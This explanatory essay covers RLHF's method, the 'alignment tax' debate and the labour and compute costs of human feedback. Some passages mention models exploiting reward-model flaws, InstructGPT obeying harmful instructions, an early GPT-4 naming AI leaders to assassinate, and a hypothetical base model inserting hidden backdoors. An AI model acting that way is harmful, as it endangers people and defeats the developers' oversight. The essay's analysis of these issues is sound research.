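# Is RLHF worth its cost? The alignment tax on deployed language models

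## What is RLHF, and what is an alignment tax?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model rates highly. In 2022 OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3, a text predictor that it sold to software developers, into InstructGPT, and the success of ChatGPT later that year made RLHF famous. An alignment tax is any extra money, extra time or lost ability that results from making an AI system do what people want, compared with deploying the system without that work.

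### What a base model does with a request

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, a developer runs a very large collection of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives a high probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is the base model, which *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes as a "document generator".

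A base model responds to a request by continuing the document. Requests on the web often appear in lists of similar requests, so a plausible continuation is more requests. Fortune (2022) gave the example of a customer who asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and may get similar phrases instead of an explanation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, includes two real examples. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. When asked what a certain list does in a short program, it wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. The team chose these prompts to show the behaviour, and GPT-3 answered the programming question about half the time.

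Larger models do this too. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and a calendar note about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training that base model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops, so only its answer is in a form a customer could use.

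Skilled users could get good work out of GPT-3 by including a few worked examples in the prompt. But they had to write a document that would naturally continue with the output they wanted.

### The pipeline, step by step

Post-training covers everything a developer does to the model after text prediction. Ouyang and colleagues set out the version that became the textbook recipe.

RLHF starts with demonstrations of good answers. About 40 contractors hired by OpenAI wrote these for some 13,000 prompts, which came partly from customers and partly from the contractors themselves. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model to imitate the answers. The training rule is still next-token prediction, but the text now consists of requests followed by proper replies, so the model learns to reply.

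*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives several reasons to go beyond training on demonstrations. Good demonstrations are slow and expensive to write. Qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity have no single correct answer to imitate. People also find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. This last reason matters because open-ended writing and brainstorming, which have no answer key, made up about 57% of the customer prompts that OpenAI's contractors classified.

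So the second step collects comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from the model. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, which makes this a cheap way of gathering them. The comparisons train a reward model, a language model whose output layer now gives a single number, the score r, for any prompt and answer. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

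P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance of winning the comparison. If A scores one point higher, the formula gives it a 73% chance, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the choices people made.

Only the gap between two scores affects the result, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The formula also assumes a single scale for everyone. If half the labellers strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the fitted scores come out equal, as they would if nobody had a preference. Disagreement of this kind was common. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by labellers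 whose data they were trained on, and 70% of those made by other labellers.

In the third step, the language model answers prompts from a further set of 31,000, for which nobody wrote or ranked answers. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) slightly adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A developer can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers, fit a new reward model and repeat this step.

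The RLHF Book stresses that the RLHF signal, unlike that of SFT, applies to the whole answer instead of to each token in turn and includes negative examples. An SFT demonstration shows only an acceptable reply, whereas a comparison also shows what to avoid.

### The objective and its solution

Pushing the score up without limit would go wrong, because the reward model is only an estimate of what people like. Liu and colleagues describe the danger: the language model drifts far from its starting behaviour and arrives at answers that score well because of some flaw in the reward model. The usual remedy is to charge for drift. For each prompt x, training looks for the new model π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

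(average of r(x, y)) − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

π₀ is the starting model, normally the one that came out of SFT, and the average is over the answers y that the new model produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the old one would rarely have given. The weight λ sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of divergence, so a higher λ keeps the new model closer to π₀, even when moving further away would earn a higher reward.

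This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to study how training shifts behaviour:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/λ), then divides by the total, Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to one. If we call the right-hand side q, we can rewrite the objective as λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is a penalty that vanishes only when π equals q, so q is the best choice.

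A light penalty can turn a moderate majority preference into an almost invariable answer. Suppose the starting model gives answer A nine times in ten and answer B one time in ten, and labellers prefer B in three comparisons out of four. The odds in favour of B are three to one, so under the Bradley–Terry formula B's score is higher by log 3, or about 1.1. With λ = 1, the solution multiplies the ratio of B to A by 3, from 1:9 to 3:9, so B appears a quarter of the time. With λ = 0.5, the factor is 3² = 9, and the two answers appear equally often. With λ = 0.1, the factor is 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and B appears more than 99.9% of the time, even though labellers preferred A in a quarter of comparisons.

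The solution also limits what RLHF can do. Because it multiplies each answer's starting probability, an answer that starts at zero stays at zero, and one with a tiny probability needs a very large reward to become likely. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly says that the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that prompts rarely brought out, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. However, the formula is an idealisation. PPO only approximates it, and a real network cannot adjust each answer's probability independently.

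The original papers use β in opposite ways. Ouyang and colleagues write β for the penalty weight called λ here, while Shapira and colleagues write β for 1/λ, so a large β means a strong penalty in the first paper and a weak one in the second.

### What the label covers in 2026

Strictly speaking, RLHF requires human comparisons of model outputs and reinforcement learning that uses a reward learned from those comparisons. Commercial developers now combine it with other methods, and outsiders can rarely tell in what proportions. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, most providers rely heavily on RLHF but disclose little about the process, and one major provider uses Constitutional AI, in which an AI model gives the feedback based on written principles.

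Other rewards involve no preference data. For mathematics and code, developers use verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer against a known solution or runs a set of tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer hybrid for open-ended tasks, in which an AI judge marks an answer against a list of explicit criteria and combines the marks into one score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does use preference data, but it trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop (Türkoğlu, *Large Language Models*, 2026).

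*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a recipe from Amazon, shows how these pieces fit together. It puts an open base model through eight stages. SFT on nine million examples comes first, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, on coding and on following instructions, then three stages of practice with tools, and finally a stage the team labels RLHF. The team ordered the stages mainly by how easily a model could game the reward, and put the preference reward last because they trusted it least. In creative writing, where no checker exists, that last stage raised the model's win rate on a benchmark from 39% to 53%. The team commissioned no new human annotation for any part of the recipe, so the human feedback in this "RLHF" is at best second-hand.

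The RLHF Book calls RLHF "now just one piece of post-training", but people still say "RLHF" when they mean all of post-training. This loose usage confuses estimates of RLHF's costs, because a drop in ability after post-training may come from SFT or from a badly chosen verifiable reward. Only an experiment that isolates the preference stage can show that RLHF caused the drop.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

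The same pipeline can train a model towards different ends, depending on what the labellers reward. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, defined an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for details it lacks. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory output and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. The team recognised that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict whenever a user asks for help in harming someone else.

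OpenAI settled the conflict in favour of the user during training. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The resulting model followed instructions, including harmful ones. It wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but much more when told to be toxic. OpenAI conceded that following instructions more closely might make the models easier to misuse, and described reliable refusal as an open research problem.

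Training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness affect customers differently, which matters when judging whether RLHF is worthwhile. Training for helpfulness moves the model towards what a paying user asked for, so any drawbacks come with an obvious benefit. Training for harmlessness makes the model withhold some answers that a user wanted, often for the sake of other people, and a model that refuses too readily also rejects legitimate requests. InstructGPT is the best-documented early case of RLHF, but its results mostly concern helpfulness and don't establish what is lost when a model refuses.

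### The alignment tax

The phrase "alignment tax" comes from the alignment research community. Wiktionary's entry traces it to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant what he gives up by insisting on an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants, rather than one that is simply as competent as possible.

Askell and colleagues were among the first to measure such a tax on language models. They used a mild intervention, a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant behaves politely and helpfully, and compared test scores with and without it. On two sets of programming problems, the small models did worse with the prompt, perhaps because it confused them, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the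 prompt slightly lowered scores for models of all sizes. The team headed this part of the paper "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", a fair description because the prompt helped or hurt depending on the model and the test. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, though, and the team warned that heavier interventions might well reduce performance.

Ouyang and colleagues used the same phrase a few months later for a loss that did come from RLHF, a fall in scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Many writers, Türkoğlu among them, still use "alignment tax" in this narrow sense. The broader sense, which LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* sets out, also takes in developers' time and extra computing. It runs between two extremes. With no tax at all, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of a system's usefulness, and the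 choice is between an unaligned system and none. (LessWrong treats "safety tax" as a synonym, but some researchers keep that term for ability lost through training a model to refuse.)

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team during the InstructGPT work, split the broad sense into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is the drop in ability on a task from the unaligned model to the aligned one. Leike defines it separately for each capability, so a model can incur a tax on translation while improving at question answering. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, including researchers' time, computing and labellers' pay. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to get from a pre-trained model to one aligned well enough to release. RLHF is prone to delay because its steps come in sequence. Developers can't train a reward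 model until they have the comparisons, and each step usually needs some debugging.

Benchmark points are hard to weigh against dollars, so Leike proposed measuring the tax in extra computing. If the aligned model needs T% more computing while it answers to match its performance before alignment, the tax is T%. One simple way to use more computing is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and a scorer, such as the reward model, picks the best. A model that must always write two answers to match the unaligned model does twice the work, so its tax is 100%.

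Leike's second example contains a slip. If the model needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, he multiplies four by 10% and gets 40%, but by his own definition the figure should be 30%. On a hundred tasks, the unaligned model writes a hundred answers. The aligned model writes one answer for each of ninety tasks and four for each of the other ten, for a total of 130, which is 30% more. The 40% figure also counts the first answer on each hard task, which the model would have written anyway. By that method, the case where the model always needs two answers would come out at 200% instead of 100%. In general, if the model needs N answers on a share p of tasks, the tax is p × (N − 1).

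The conversion assumes that more attempts can recover the performance lost in training, which will not always be true. If the aligned model almost never produces the right answer, or if the scorer cannot recognise it, the tax in these units has no finite value. Where the conversion does work, it shows why a developer would fear a performance tax more than a development tax of similar size, because the company pays for development once but pays for the extra computing on every answer it sells. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who use a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers. He pointed to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he added that the products differed in other ways too.

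The alignment tax also depends on what counts as performance. Standard benchmarks test whether a model can do a task that has been set up properly for it, so they don't measure how hard it is to get a base model to attempt the task. Leike judged that, with this difficulty included, the performance tax on language models was strongly negative for most uses, meaning the aligned model was the better product. He guessed that most of OpenAI's customers would prefer InstructGPT to a base model of similar size, even if the base model got a lot of extra computing. His estimate suggests that alignment work can bring its developer a windfall, but it left out refusals and content restrictions, which can reduce the aligned model's advantage.

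## Why would anyone say that RLHF pays for itself?

The argument grew out of a worry, raised by Ouyang and colleagues, that developers might not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax, because the tax gives people a reason to use models that are less aligned but more capable. Leike added in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a company with no competitors would hesitate, because customers pay less for a weaker model, high development costs discourage the investment, and each day of delay means missing sales to people who would have bought the unaligned version.

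Paul Christiano distinguished two broad responses to the alignment tax: getting companies to accept it, by persuading them one at a time or helping them coordinate, and finding ways to lower it. OpenAI presented RLHF as a way to lower it. The InstructGPT team reversed most of the drop in test scores that the training had caused, and called the result good news for RLHF as a "low-tax alignment technique".

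Another of their results makes "tax" look like the wrong word. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. RLHF had apparently improved helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in size, so the team concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was, for the time being, more cost-effective than training larger ones. They limited this conclusion to the kinds of task their customers were sending. It also rests on ratings by paid labellers, which are only indirect evidence of what a customer would pay.

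### From a low tax to a windfall

Some advocates of commercial safety work call RLHF an alignment windfall, meaning alignment work that a company expects to raise its profit within about a year. On this view, RLHF is expensive at the start, but the developer easily recovers the money because the model becomes more valuable. They argue that companies look for profitable ideas and cut whatever seems wasteful, so a safety measure that loses money is always at risk of being dropped. Companies can only choose among the ideas they know about, so finding and publicising windfalls becomes a form of safety work. A law that penalises unsafe models, or a customer who pays extra for a safe one, can also turn a tax into a windfall with no change in the technique.

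*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), a LessWrong post from the company AE Studio, makes the boldest version of the argument. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry treats zero tax as the best case, but AE Studio proposed a better one, in which the properties that make a system aligned also make it more capable. A developer that skipped alignment would then have a worse product to sell. AE Studio considers the commercial pull towards more powerful AI practically impossible to resist, so it hopes for safety methods that even a company indifferent to safety would have to adopt to keep up.

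RLHF was the main example in AE Studio's post on negative alignment taxes. AE Studio argued that the leading labs all use RLHF, probably because it improves task performance and conversation rather than because they fear a catastrophe. GPT-4 is both more useful and more aligned than its base model, and Anthropic had reported alignment bonuses in its larger models. AE Studio conceded that RLHF is flawed and probably won't work on much more advanced systems. It treated RLHF as a proof of concept and called the wider idea of a negative tax "fairly speculative and optimistic".

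The post also drew on a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 65% disagreed that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals, and about 70% disagreed that nobody should do alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities. The survey is weak support. As one reader pointed out, "some probability" could be tiny and "mutually exclusive" rules out any overlap, so even a researcher very wary of advancing capabilities could reject both.

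In a follow-up, *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025), AE Studio compared alignment to solar power, which fell from $100 a watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. Even buyers who don't care about the climate now choose solar for its price. The comparison is more helpful on cost than on benefit. Solar power reduces emissions when it replaces electricity from coal or gas, but RLHF improves a base model that few people wanted to use directly, so it may increase the use of AI rather than replace less aligned models.

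The follow-up listed ten papers in which alignment techniques improved performance, though several involve alignment only in a loose sense. One describes a search procedure in which a model combines and refines its own candidate answers to planning problems. Another is about reducing the alignment tax of RLHF, and so assumes that RLHF has one. AE Studio itself accepted that not every alignment technique will have a negative tax.

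### Profitable compared with what?

"RLHF pays for itself" can mean that RLHF is profitable for the developer, that this profit will keep developers using it, or that RLHF is good for society. Writers often fail to distinguish these claims, but someone could accept any one of them and reject the others.

The first consideration is profit, which the table below illustrates with invented figures. The units could be millions of dollars. Earnings are revenue minus the cost of running the model for customers. The RLHF column covers the whole pipeline, including its SFT stage. The pipeline costs 8, and delay reduces sales by 5.

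| Invented figures | Base model | SFT only | RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earnings | 10 | 85 | 100 |
| Cost and delay | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| What remains | 10 | 80 | 87 |
| Gain over the base model | – | 70 | 77 |

RLHF brings a net gain of only 7 over stopping after SFT. It looks much better against the base model, where the net gain is 77 for a cost of 13, but the developer would have gained 70 of that from SFT alone.

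That margin depends heavily on what customers would have paid for the SFT model, which the developer may never observe. If they would have paid 93 instead of 85, SFT would leave 88 and adding RLHF would lose the company 1. If they would have paid only 60, RLHF's margin would be 32. The gain over the base model is 77 in both cases, so a comparison with the base model can't show whether the RLHF stage was worth adding. Researchers still dispute how well SFT alone would have done.

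Lost ability shouldn't be deducted separately from profit, because revenue already reflects it. Suppose RLHF makes the model worse at translation, and that without this flaw it would have earned 104. Customers paid 100 for the model as it was, so the loss of 4 is already in the figures. Subtracting another 4 would count it twice and give a gain of 73 instead of 77. If a developer buys extra computing to make up for lost ability, that belongs in the cost of running the model, and the sales it saves are already in revenue. A performance tax measured in benchmark points is still useful for explaining why revenue is lower than it might have been.

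### Would profit keep developers using it?

AE Studio supports the claim about adoption by noting that every leading lab uses RLHF, including some that seem to care little about alignment. This is decent evidence that each lab expected to lose by going without it, but it doesn't show that RLHF made the labs richer as a group.

To see why, suppose that in the invented example a developer earns 100 from RLHF only while its rivals sell SFT models. Once they all have RLHF, they compete on price and each earns 88, which leaves 75 after cost and delay. They would all have been better off if they had all stayed with SFT, which left each of them 80. But a company that went back to SFT on its own would be selling an inferior product. If it earned 40, it would have 35 left. Competition therefore keeps every company using RLHF, much as AE Studio described, even though adopting it has lowered all their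 profits. Customers get better models at lower prices.

Companies can also drop a technique that is profitable. If a cheaper form of feedback produced a model that earned the same amount, they would switch to it, whatever it did for safety. Companies have a commercial incentive to give customers what they pay for at the lowest cost, and RLHF is one way to do that. This matters most for refusals and other restrictions that protect people who aren't customers. Leike's warning about competitive markets assumed that nobody enforces the same standards on every company. Without such enforcement, a company might keep the part of RLHF that makes a model helpful and spend less on the part that makes it harmless.

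Good evidence on this point would come from moments when the incentives changed, such as when a cheaper method appeared or a safety measure began to drive customers away. Universal use of RLHF among the labs at a given moment mainly shows that it suits them at that moment. The definition of a windfall has a similar limit, because it counts profit over roughly a year, and a technique's safety benefits may matter most much later.

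### What the developer's accounts leave out

Even a profitable technique with a secure future could be bad for society. One reader of AE Studio's post pointed out that RLHF can train a model to write convincing spam, by rewarding text that sounds human and makes people want to buy, and thought this easier than training a model to catch such spam. In the invented example, suppose that releasing the RLHF model instead of the SFT model causes an extra 10 of external cost. The developer still makes its extra 7, but society as a whole is 3 worse off. If the RLHF model also spared outsiders 10 of harm by refusing dangerous requests, the overall gain would be 7 again. The developer's accounts include neither external amount, so even perfect information about its profit wouldn't show whether society gains.

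*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the commercial value of alignment from its value to the public. Alignment makes AI systems more useful and can also reduce the risk of accidents and misuse, often through the same technique. The paper advises governments and charities to favour work that reduces large-scale risks a lot relative to how much usefulness it adds, since companies already have strong reasons to make their products useful. This advice complicates the windfall argument, because the more profitable RLHF is, the more likely it is that companies would have developed it anyway, and the weaker the case for spending public money on it.

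They also described what they call a dangerous valley, in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. As an invented example, suppose releasing a system is worth 50 to the developer and 80 to society, while a serious accident would cost the developer 100 and society 1,000. The developer gains on average if the chance of an accident is below 50%, but society gains only if it is below 8%. If alignment work cuts the chance from 60% to 20%, the developer releases the system, and society's expected result falls from zero to 80 − 200, a loss of 120. Better alignment, or a regulator able to block the release, would avoid the loss.

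Guest and colleagues offered the valley as a possibility and did not estimate how much of the risk or benefit falls to developers. The mechanism requires only that a developer's share of the harm differ from its share of the gain, so it can operate even if no one misjudges the risk.

The effect of RLHF depends heavily on what the labellers reward, as an early version of GPT-4 shows. OpenAI first used RLHF to make the model as helpful as possible, then used more RLHF to make it harmless. Between those two stages, a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, and the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field, giving names and reasons. Supporters of the windfall argument cite this case because such a model would have been a liability for OpenAI, so making it safer was good business. But RLHF had also produced the dangerous version. Guest and colleagues noted that this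 version was in some sense more aligned than the first public release of GPT-4, since it did its best to satisfy any request, and that releasing it would have increased the risk of misuse. They added that nobody had suggested OpenAI meant to release it.

It also matters whose preferences the training serves. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of their labellers and researchers, on prompts chosen by OpenAI's customers. They acknowledged that a customer might want a model that keeps people on the customer's platform as long as possible, which those people may not want. For most of the project, customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. People affected by a model without using it had no say. Revenue has the same limitation, since it reflects only what paying customers want.

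Evidence for the social claim would therefore have to compare the harms and benefits to outsiders with what would have happened without RLHF. General trends in model behaviour don't settle the claim. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have also become more aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes of their new abilities. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, is more critical. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that projects such as RLHF blurred the line between alignment and capabilities research so badly that "alignment research" no longer reliably means work that is good for the world.

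### Is a cost that pays still a tax?

Many replies to AE Studio's post objected to the phrase "negative alignment tax". One reader thought the word "tax" should apply only to alignment methods that fail to increase capabilities cost-effectively, so if 90% of methods paid for themselves, the other 10% would still make up an alignment tax. The reader also argued that if a lab knows a cheaper way to gain the same capability, money spent on alignment is still a tax even when it brings some return.

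AE Studio replied that this risked becoming a dispute about definitions, and that it was actually claiming some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to gain certain capabilities. This claim is testable, but the post's evidence isn't enough to establish it. The evidence is that GPT-4 is more useful than its base model, which corresponds to the 77 in the invented example. To show that RLHF was the best use of the money, the post would have to compare it with the next-best method, where the margin in the example was 7.

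Another reader argued that the tax can't fall below zero. Labellers who receive no particular instructions will probably reward both helpful and ethical answers, so RLHF may improve both together. But the reader doubted that the model would be any less capable if a developer told labellers to reward helpfulness alone, and thought it might be more capable. In this view, refusals are a positive tax on users who want something the model won't do. AE Studio replied by distinguishing techniques that a developer could use for either purpose from techniques whose gain in capability is integral to how they work. It put RLHF in the second group because GPT-4 differs from its base model in far more than refusals.

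That reply explains why RLHF as a whole is valuable but doesn't show that the harmlessness part causes no loss. A later comment on *The case for a negative alignment tax* pointed out that post-training mixes training for usefulness with training to withhold dangerous answers, so a net gain can hide a loss from refusals. In the invented example, the gain of 77 might consist of a gain of 80 from helpfulness and a loss of 3 from refusals.

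A developer with no interest in safety can use any training method that a careful developer can, including RLHF. Its most profitable possible product must therefore earn at least as much as the most profitable one that also meets a safety requirement. This means the alignment tax can't be negative when measured against the best unrestricted product, but it easily can be when measured against a raw base model, which nobody has yet trained to be useful. AE Studio used the second comparison and many of its critics had something closer to the first in mind, which explains much of the disagreement.

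One critic made a similar point about future systems that pursue their own goals, arguing that such a system will achieve its goal less well if it must also serve someone else's. AE Studio's chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, replied that this was a reason to build systems whose own goals include other people's interests. Changing the system's goal in this way might remove its internal conflict, but a rival could still build a system with the narrower goal, and that system might achieve it better.

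A positive tax may also be hard to recognise. Another reader imagined a base model that usually didn't do what it was asked but, with the right prompt and some luck, wrote professional-looking code, occasionally with a deliberate and well-hidden backdoor. After RLHF, the same model reliably wrote beginner's code with no backdoors. Most customers might well prefer the second model, so revenue would rise even though RLHF had destroyed a real ability. This fictional example shows that a profitable technique can reduce a model's best performance in a way that average ratings would not reveal.

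Some objections were about safety itself. One reader claimed that RLHF makes alignment worse by hiding failures, so its commercial success counts as a large positive tax. AE Studio replied that this is empirically false for current models, which by default won't explain how to make anthrax, largely because of techniques like RLHF. Both could be right, since the reader was asking whether humanity is closer to solving alignment and AE Studio was describing how today's models behave.

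Another reply distinguished how alignment work affects a system's usefulness from how much harder it is to build safe advanced AI than dangerous advanced AI. RLHF could make products more useful without narrowing that gap in difficulty, and could even widen it if the same training helped careless developers more. AE Studio agreed that better performance from alignment research doesn't necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. It hoped for techniques that improve both safety and capability, and do so well enough that companies choose them over methods offering similar gains in capability alone. Whether RLHF is such a technique depends on whether another training method would have made models equally useful while doing less for safety.

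## What does RLHF cost in money, labour and time?

OpenAI published enough about InstructGPT to give a rough idea of its cost. About 40 contractors produced the 13,000 demonstrations and 33,000 rankings. OpenAI hired them through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

Ouyang and colleagues measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations a second. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pre-training. Together the two runs used about 1.8% as much compute as pre-training. Almost all of that went on going beyond SFT, because reinforcement learning needed 12 times as much compute as SFT.

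The team still looked for savings. It used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of 175 billion, partly to save computing and partly because training the larger one could be unstable. It also had only one contractor label most comparisons, "for cost reasons". Several labels per comparison would have shown where contractors disagreed, but would have multiplied the labelling cost.

That bill was probably modest. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the RLHF Book, puts the 2026 price of one piece of human preference data at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. At $1 to $10 each, 33,000 ranking tasks would cost $33,000 to $330,000, or somewhat more if ranking nine answers takes much longer than choosing between two.

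### Why the project cost more than its computing

Jan Leike's estimate of the total is much higher than 1.8%. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. He included computing, the researchers' work, the RLHF software, and hiring and managing labellers. If he was right, the two final training runs made up between about a tenth (1.8 out of 20) and a third (1.8 out of 5) of the alignment cost. The rest was mostly people and experiments. Leike called his figure "pretty rough" and gave no breakdown, but he was in a good position to guess because he helped lead the project.

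Most of this cost doesn't depend on the size of the model. Leike thought aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar effort. If the work cost 10% as much as GPT-3, the same work on a model ten times as expensive would add only 1%. The percentage may not fall that far in practice, because the computing needed for reinforcement learning grows with the model, and Leike expected companies to put larger teams on more expensive models.

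Experience also saves time. OpenAI took about nine months to build its first pipeline for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, it could produce "a pretty good model" within three months because it could reuse much of the code and data. Neither figure includes time spent holding back a finished model on safety grounds. RLHF itself accounts for only part of the three months, since a developer that stopped after SFT would still have to collect prompts and demonstrations and evaluate the result. Leike warned that the saving might not last, because once models do work that people struggle to judge, developers will need AI tools to help, and those tools were still under development.

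Buying human preference data also takes time, as Lambert explains in the RLHF Book. A small contract might cost about $500,000 and deliver data in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer expects to throw away much of the early data while the two sides refine the instructions, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Suppliers schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, so a lab that falls behind can't easily postpone delivery. Comparisons are most useful when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a developer can't stockpile them for years. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of this data probably never contributes to a final model.

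### How the bill has grown

Zhu and Kang estimated in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that spending on data labelling in 2024 was about 3.1 times the marginal cost of training compute. They added up the estimated revenues of the main data suppliers, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and compared the total with reported computing costs for leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

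The two totals don't cover the same activity. The suppliers' revenue includes everything they sold to any customer, while the computing total includes only the final training runs of a handful of models. The computing total leaves out data centres and earlier research, as Zhu and Kang acknowledged. The estimate is good evidence that human data had become expensive, but weak evidence that labs spent more on it than on computing as a whole.

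Their estimate of growth is harder to accept. They reported that labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, and attributed this largely to Mercor. But Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts Mercor's annualised revenue at only $34.6 million at the end of 2024, when Scale AI was earning about $870 million a year. A company that small could not have caused an 88-fold rise in a total that included Scale AI. The figure may be an average of the suppliers' separate growth rates, which would give a tiny company as much weight as a large one.

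Zhu and Kang also compared the costs of data and computing for two models, assuming that each example cost $100 to label. The Chinese company MiniMax spent about $500,000 on computing to train its M1 model with reinforcement learning on some 140,000 examples. Human labelling would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. They noted that even at $10 an example, the data would cost about three times as much as the computing. The two costs would be equal at about $3.60 an example, which is well above the price of the cheapest human comparisons and well below the cost of an hour with a specialist. The other model, a small one that writes database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 annotations that they valued at $60,000.

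Suppliers' revenues have since risen sharply. Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of it, or nearly $560 million, came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised gross revenue reached $3 billion by the end of October. The Information also reported that Handshake, a competitor that began as a job site for graduates, increased its annualised revenue from AI training from $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion.

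Gross revenue is everything customers pay, including the money passed on to contractors, so it is a reasonable guide to what the labs spend. Summarising The Information's reporting, 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, put the contractors' share at about two-thirds. That would be about $410 million for the first half of 2026.

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that recruiters offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120. At that rate, half an hour of a physicist's time costs $85, so Zhu and Kang's figure of $100 per example is plausible for difficult work.

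### How much of this is RLHF?

Much of the money now buys detailed standards for good work, written by professionals in their fields, rather than preferences between answers. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a report on a Chinese news site, chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for many jobs. Coding was an exception because developers could use verifiable rewards, but there is no automatic check for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising. AI companies therefore spent billions of dollars on the professionals' standards.

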